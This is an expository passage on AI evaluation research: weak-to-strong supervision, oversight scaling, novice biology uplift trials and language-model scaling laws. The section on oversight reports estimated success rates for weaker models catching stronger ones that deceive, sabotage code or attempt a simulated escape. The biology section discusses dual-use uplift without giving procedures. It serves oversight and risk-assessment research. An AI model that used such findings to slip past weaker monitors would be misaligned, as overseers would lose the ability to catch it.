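The worry so far depends on a model learning the flaws in the judgements it is trained on. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this has to happen. They could not study people supervising a superhuman model, so they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do without those mistakes.

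They reported the results as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

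On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it, probably because it already knew a lot about these tasks from pretraining and only needed the labels to show it what was wanted. Larger students were also less likely than smaller ones to copy their teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for staying confident in its own answer when the label disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

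The results were much worse for the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. There the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which would have meant a score of 63% in the example above. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap for a given teacher. Going in smaller steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped there but made little difference on the language tasks and none on preferences.

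Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. First, a future model will probably have learned very well how people judge things from the large amount of human writing in its training data, so predicting a human rater's verdict, errors included, may be the easiest thing for it to learn. GPT-4 had no comparable exposure to the small model's errors. Second, the pretraining text already contained examples of people doing the experiment's tasks well, which may have made the right behaviour easy to bring out, whereas no text contains examples of people showing superhuman ability.

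A more radical approach leaves out the teacher. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training examples and then trained it on those labels. Their method searches for labels that are each as predictable as possible from the others, and rules out contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. On three benchmarks, which covered common misconceptions, checking solutions to mathematics problems and judging which answer is more helpful, the resulting models did as well as models trained on the benchmarks' own labels. They also did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels, which suggests that ordinary people's judgements were holding the models back.

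They then built a chat assistant this way, without human labels for the reward model. It beat a similar assistant trained with human supervision, though another model judged the comparison.

The method can't find a preference that the model has no strong concept of. If someone prefers poems about the sun, for example, it does no better than chance. It also can't handle long inputs, which are often the hardest for people to judge. The procedure doesn't refer to the truth, so it works only if the true labels are also the ones that the model scores as most coherent. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could check this because their benchmarks came with answers, but nobody would have the answers to questions beyond human experts.

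### How oversight depends on the gap

Burns and colleagues' student had no reason to resist its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the less friendly case, in which a stronger model tries to get something past a weaker one. They measured success with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the chance that an overseer beats its opponent is

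1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. These ratings measure skill at a particular game, so an opponent that is 400 points better in general may have a larger or smaller advantage in that game. Engels and colleagues therefore had models of different abilities play four games against each other, and fitted lines showing how skill at each side of each game rises with general ability.

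They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general. The estimates allow the overseer to work in steps, using each trusted model to check a slightly stronger one before trusting that one to check the next. The estimated success rate was 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape, 10.0% in finding sabotaged code, 13.5% in a party game about spotting a hidden enemy and 51.7% in a debate where the overseer judges which side is right. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

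The fitted lines also give some reason for hope. In debates on one set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. A well-chosen format might therefore let an overseer handle a wider capability gap than it could in another game. But these games were simple, the models were following instructions to deceive, and the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

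Engels and colleagues took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, which scores models by which answers users prefer. They acknowledge that some of the oddities in their results may reflect users' preferences more than the models' capability.

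## What untrained people can do with a model's help

Many assessments of AI's dangers assume that a novice can't do skilled work even with good advice. This assumption matters most in biology, where models can already describe work that could cause great harm, and safety depends partly on most people being unable to carry it out. In the largest trial so far, novices with access to models were no more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and the models often gave bad advice, so it did not really test what novices can do with good advice.

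### How a trial measures uplift

Uplift is how much better people perform with a model and ordinary resources, such as internet search, than with those resources alone. A novice who succeeds with a model might have succeeded with a search engine too, so one such success is weak evidence of uplift. Comparing people who choose to use models with people who don't isn't much better, because the first group may be keener or more able to begin with. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the model at random, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and any large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

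Researchers often report uplift as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Statisticians call it "risk" even when the outcome is good. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. Readers need the rates as well as the ratio, since a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models and was then randomly assigned to one of two groups. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, 76 people worked with only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that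 normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques, and they had to work out for themselves what each task required.

There were five tasks. Three of them formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't replicate on its own. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and they counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the success rates for single tasks:

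| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. The model group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step.

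### What the null result can exclude

In the last row of the table, the model group's 5.2% is four people and the internet group's 6.6% is five. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate between about 1.6% and 17% with a model. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold gain, but its data are consistent with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to a quarter.

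Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, though it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also compatible with no effect. (The earlier interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) This estimate uses more information than the comparison of four successes with five, but it deserves less confidence than a planned analysis because the researchers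 decided on it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

A larger trial would have narrowed these intervals but left some questions about danger open. We can learn little from an average over 77 students about the most capable or persistent person among a million users. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and people's skill in using them will all improve.

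### How gains accumulate over a chain of steps

An average gain of 1.42 per task sounds modest, but small gains can add up when a project succeeds only if every step does. If each of five independent steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole chain succeeds

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8% of the time.

If help raises each step to 80%, the figure becomes

0.8⁵ ≈ 32.8%.

The chance of success at each of the five steps has risen by a third, so the chance of finishing has more than quadrupled ((4/3)⁵ is about 4.2). Someone who tested the steps separately and found only modest gains could badly underestimate the effect on the whole project.

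The need for hands-on skill could prevent most of this gain. Suppose one of the five steps depends on a steady hand or a practised eye, and novices manage it 10% of the time whatever the model advises. Improving the other four steps from 60% to 80% then roughly triples the chance of finishing, from 1.3% to 4.1%, but even perfect advice on those four steps could not raise it above 10%. As models improved, the chance of finishing would rise quickly and then level off, unless they could also help with the remaining step.

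Multiplying the success rates is also correct only if people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. At the other extreme, the same people succeed at every step. If 60% succeed at each step, then 60% finish the chain, and raising each step to 80% raises the share who finish only to 80%, a gain of one third.

The trial seems to lie between these extremes. Multiplying the internet group's rates for the three core tasks gives about 1.2%, far below the 6.6% who completed all three, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, and presumably also because the more able participants did well at several tasks. The pooled analysis estimated that models make people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the 1.42 would give 2.9 instead, but that would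 wrongly treat the tasks as independent.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to put into words, and it is the usual explanation for why written advice isn't enough. Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how a technique looks when it goes well. But growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, was the core task at which novices did best, even without a model.

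In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but doubt that every dangerous outcome requires it. If they are right, the step in the example above might not stay at 10% for long, because someone with several months to spare could practise.

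The trial's worst surprise was the DNA task, where the model group did slightly worse. Part of that task was choosing the right materials at a computer, which takes no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which suggests that most failed at the laboratory bench. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

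This changes the estimate of how much manual skill mattered. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, but 12 out of 29 is 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues call the second figure an upper estimate of success at the bench, since nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. They also found that the models had often given incorrect advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, one of the trial's researchers similarly describes answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

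The participants seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. A novice is unlikely to spot a wrong answer that an expert would reject immediately, so the same model could be much more useful to someone with training.

Bad advice from models is also a less lasting obstacle than novices' lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that they handle badly written prompts, which novices are likely to write, much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Novices might still fail to follow a newer model's correct advice, but that advice removes one of the reasons the novices in 2025 failed.

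### Work that stays on a screen

Models help novices much more when the task is to answer a question or write a plan. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without models, and the novices with models outperformed the experts on three of them.

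However, the novices often did worse than the models they were using. On one virology troubleshooting test, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novices may not have had those latest models, so the comparison may exaggerate how far they fell short of the models they used. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on many of their tasks, and concluded that people were not getting as much help from the models as they could.

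The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times their odds would mean a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

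The institute's laboratory findings are harder to compare with Hong's, because it reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help but gives no success rates for people with or without one. It also found that people who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Participants chose how much to ask, so neither result shows whether heavier use affects success. For example, both keen people and people who are stuck might ask more questions.

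Customer support is one ordinary job in which novices gained the most from a model's help. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 support agents at a software company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies in text chats with customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents, while the most experienced hardly benefited, perhaps because the assistant had learned from conversations like theirs.

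The support agents had several advantages over the novices in the laboratory. The model's output was in the form the job required, so an agent could send a suggested reply almost unchanged. The agent could usually tell from the customer's response within minutes whether it had worked, whereas a mistake in the laboratory might not show for days. The company had many examples of good replies for the assistant to learn from. The agents could also already do the job, at least slowly. The study measured how much faster they became, whereas risk assessments are about whether a model lets people do something they could not do at all.

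### Decisions before the next trial

Experts and forecasters expected the laboratory trial to find much more uplift than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. Virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Good test scores probably led the respondents to expect too much. The forecasters in Bowman's account had erred in the other direction, underestimating how fast models would improve at tests.

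After learning the results, the same forecasters gave a median estimate for the model group of 7% in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. These forecasts look low if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, since advice can improve much faster than that, but they make more sense if most of the difficulty was in doing the lab work by hand.

Trials take too long to settle such questions before a model's release. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, a co-author of the trial notes that developers released four leading models while it ran. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposes a new trial about every six months to check the results of quicker tests, though he warns that this wouldn't help with a release that a developer can't reverse. He also wants developers to have safeguards ready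 before a trial shows they are needed.

Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a risk is a much lower standard of evidence than a significant result in a trial, but the null result of 2025 doesn't show that the models are safe.

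Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with the model than with the internet alone. The assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. Such biologists already have much of the practical skill that novices lack, so a barrier that depends on inexperience would do little to stop them.

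## Extrapolating training loss and benchmark scores

Extrapolation has been far more accurate for a language model's average error than for its abilities. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately forecast its final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But an earlier formula of the same kind had led laboratories to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Some test scores have also jumped or reversed direction at scales where earlier trends did not predict it.

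### A formula for the loss

The loss is a model's average penalty in pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that predicts the loss from two numbers:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to its limited training. The constants *A* and *B* set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers train many small models and fit the five constants to the results.

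Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366 from Hoffmann's data. With these values, the formula gives the following losses for Gopher and Chinchilla, two models that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained with about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from training | Total loss |
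|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher has four times as many parameters, but it trained on so little text that its total loss is higher.

The formula can also show how best to divide a budget. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by about *a*%, and training on 1% fewer tokens raises the training term by about *b*%. The best split is the one where these two changes cancel out:

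a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

If *C* grows and the two sides stay equal, the best *N* grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best *D* in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). When *a* and *b* are equal, both grow with the square root of the budget.

### Two rules for a larger budget

Two years before Hoffmann's study, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reached a very different rule. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. For 100 times the computation, Kaplan's rule therefore implies

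100^0.73 ≈ 29 times the parameters and 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times the tokens,

while Hoffmann's implies ten times as many of each. The disagreement grows with the distance of the extrapolation. For 10,000 times the computation, Kaplan's rule calls for about 830 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens, and Hoffmann's for 100 times as many of each.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and other developers acted accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of about that size should have been trained on 11 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times as many.

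To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the exam questions in MMLU correctly, while Gopher answered 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher averaged 54.4%. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

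Chinchilla also had a somewhat different training procedure, and it was trained on more text, which may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests where they thought this likely. They also acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla did much better on most tasks with a quarter of the parameters, which is hard to explain if Kaplan's rule was right.

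### Why Kaplan's rule was wrong

The mistake in Kaplan's work came from how the researchers had measured and trained their smallest models. Even so, the loss fell smoothly as computation, data or parameters increased, with trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude and no sign of a break at the upper end.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed possible causes until it matched Hoffmann's. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best number of parameters changed as follows:

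| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's published figure of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Without it, their figure was 0.88.)

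The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, rises gradually from zero during the warm-up. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size, which for the smaller models was at least as long as the best training run. These models had to train on extra text to get past the warm-up. Small models therefore appeared to need a lot of data, so the need for data appeared to grow slowly with scale.

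Leaving out the final layer had a similar effect, because it underestimated the computation by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's study and by about 90% for the smallest. An error that shrinks as models grow looks like an effect of scale, and extending the line applies the error to sizes where its cause no longer exists. The line can still fit the data closely. In Porian's reproduction, the line with the wrong exponent had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

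Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the earlier study's error on decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that decay made little difference to the exponent, so Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have misdiagnosed the error, even though their own rule was better.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated what Kaplan's team would have seen. Kaplan's team did not count embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because excluding them gave cleaner trends. These parameters hardly matter in a large model, but they make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated models in Kaplan's size range and did not count the embeddings, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

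They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when counting all the parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings. They attribute more of the discrepancy to parameter counting than Porian and colleagues do, but they too found that the decay schedule mattered little. In their analysis, the relationship Kaplan's team measured isn't a power law at small sizes, though a straight line on a logarithmic chart approximates it well over the range the team studied.

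### The right advice from a faulty fit

Hoffmann's study also contained an error. One of its three methods for estimating the best split was to fit the formula for L(N, D). Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that Hoffmann's constants did not fit them well. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

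At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla. Anyone who used the published formula to plan a large run would have chosen a different ratio from someone who copied Chinchilla.

The original paper gave a suspiciously narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably carried out fewer than 500. The paper's other two methods gave ranges at least ten times as wide.

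The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their trend at high budgets, which suggested they might still be overestimating the best model size.

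If all the runs use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, it is also hard to predict the loss at other ratios. When every model has exactly 20 tokens per parameter, for example, the two extra terms in the formula shrink together, and we can't tell from the data how much of the improvement came from each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested predictions at ratios other than those used for fitting. In one comparison, the average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's.

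Kaplan and colleagues had themselves predicted that their laws would fail. Their law for computation had the loss falling as C^(−0.050). But their rule added data so slowly that, by their law for data, the loss could eventually fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). The two predictions contradict each other past the point where the lines cross, which they put at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

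Kaplan and colleagues warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away. In 2022, Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the estimate for the crossing. The team had found the problem by comparing two of their own formulas, which doesn't require a larger model, rather than by seeing an unexpected bend in the data.

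### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even a correct forecast of the loss leaves out most of what people want to know about a model. The losses of Gopher and Chinchilla in the table above differ by less than 0.03, yet their MMLU scores were 7.6 percentage points apart. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what seem to be qualitative changes. They compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which inventions are behind it.

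Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. For example, on a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

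Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows the danger of extrapolating from flat scores. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw one solved example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change in design, so the suggested explanation, though sensible, was unnecessary.

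Methods can also become useful only at scale. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues review, having models write out their reasoning before answering started to work better than having them answer immediately at around 100 billion parameters. One form of training on instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although a later study got it to work on smaller models of a different design. A laboratory that tested only small models would have discarded both methods.

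Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. Better training data, for instance, might let a smaller model acquire the same ability.

### Does the ability jump, or only the score?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

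| Accuracy per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Per-token accuracy rises by 15 percentage points from each row to the next. The first increase raises the score by about one point and the last by about 49. Someone who looked only at the score would see a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise, even though per-token accuracy improved steadily.

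A small test makes the flat stretch look even flatter, because a model can improve a great deal and still score zero. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 200 questions could have a true success rate of up to 1.5%. If each answer is ten tokens long, that corresponds to a per-token accuracy of up to about 66%.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on addition problems, scores rose gradually with model size, according to Quanta Magazine. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said more broadly that there was no evidence that larger models are more than the sum of their parts.

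Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell while the score stayed flat, but they couldn't use the falling loss to predict when the score would rise. They also pointed out that similar jumps occur in tests where the model only chooses between options, so a long chain of tokens can't be the whole explanation.

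Later experiments partly support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark at many points during training. It replaced the number of right answers with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value.

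Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the parameters' starting values. When the models had to add numbers of unfamiliar lengths, their results fell into two clusters, and the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure. Suppose 30% of runs at some scale learn the skill and score 95%, while the others score 5%. The average is 32%, but no model scores close to that. If larger models are more likely to learn the skill, the average will rise smoothly with scale, but a developer who can afford only one run will still see either a sudden jump or no improvement.

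A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence. But even where Schaeffer's explanation is entirely right, a smoother measure helps forecasters less than one might hope. If a forecaster predicts 95% accuracy per token and could be off by three points in either direction, the share of perfect ten-token answers could be anything from 43% to 82%.

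Users may also not care about the smooth measure. An invoice total with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that people usually care about the score that jumps and may not be able to predict it from the smooth one. It adds that researchers may not know which smooth measure to look at until the ability has appeared.

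### How well can anyone predict a benchmark score?

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 30% to the right option and 25% to the most likely wrong one, so it answers correctly. A larger model assigns them 40% and 45%, so it answers incorrectly even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as the loss on the right one.

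Forecasters commonly predict the loss, or the probability of correct answers, from the training budget, and then predict the benchmark score from that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined data from two earlier studies and in most cases found no predictable relationship between loss and score. Some scores rose and then fell, some showed no trend and some improved abruptly. A trend that held with one set of training text could disappear with another. The paper describes current practice and leaves open whether better methods will overcome these problems.

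Some later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the middle stage and fits benchmark accuracy directly to the computation used in pretraining. It also extends the formula to models with different numbers of training tokens per parameter. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to continue the curve. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

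These results conflict less than they seem. The neural predictor uses the scores a model has already achieved during training, so its forecast starts from some sign of progress. Predicting a score is hardest when every model so far has scored zero, which is also when a safety team most wants a forecast.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to solve this problem by adding hints to a benchmark, creating a series of easier versions on which small models can get some answers right. The researchers then fit a single formula to the effects of hints and training computation, and use it to predict a larger model's score without hints. If a small model can solve a problem only after seeing the first half of the solution, for instance, the amount of help it needs indicates how far it is from solving the whole problem. The paper reports accurate predictions even when the small models scored zero on the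 original test. The method depends on hints and scale continuing to affect performance in related ways, so it could fail on a task if solving it without hints requires something that none of the hinted versions tested.

Training after pretraining adds another uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that methods such as training on instructions or human preferences can substantially change a model's scores with the same pretraining computation. A chart that plots scores against pretraining computation alone can't predict these changes.

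### When larger models do worse

An extrapolation can even get the direction wrong. *Inverse Scaling* describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The contest received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11. The organisers tested each task on models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. They included unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind so that the results would not depend on the quirks of OpenAI's public models.

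The tasks were easy for people. Crowdworkers, who could use the internet, agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, and on seven tasks they agreed every time. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence that contained a misspelling. Small models usually copied the misspelling, but larger ones more often corrected it. In another, the model had to answer a question using a new value for a familiar symbol, such as 462 for π. The organisers suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the shift cipher when it wrote "changed" for "chanted".

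They found three other likely causes. Larger models may be better at imitating faults in human text, such as poor logic, much as the larger Codex models' performance fell more after buggy code. They may do an easier task that resembles the real one instead of the real one. Or they may pick up a pattern in the prompt's solved examples that doesn't apply to the final question.

A contest that pays people to find failures can't show how common those failures are. The organisers also awarded only the lowest of their three prize levels, because no task met the criteria for the others. But in most families of models, answers on the winning tasks got worse as loss fell, so a lower loss doesn't always bring better answers.

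*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that the decline reversed on six of the 11 tasks. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on all 11 either recovered at larger scale or stayed flat. Having the models write out their reasoning improved the results further, though the researchers had to write suitable examples for each task by hand.

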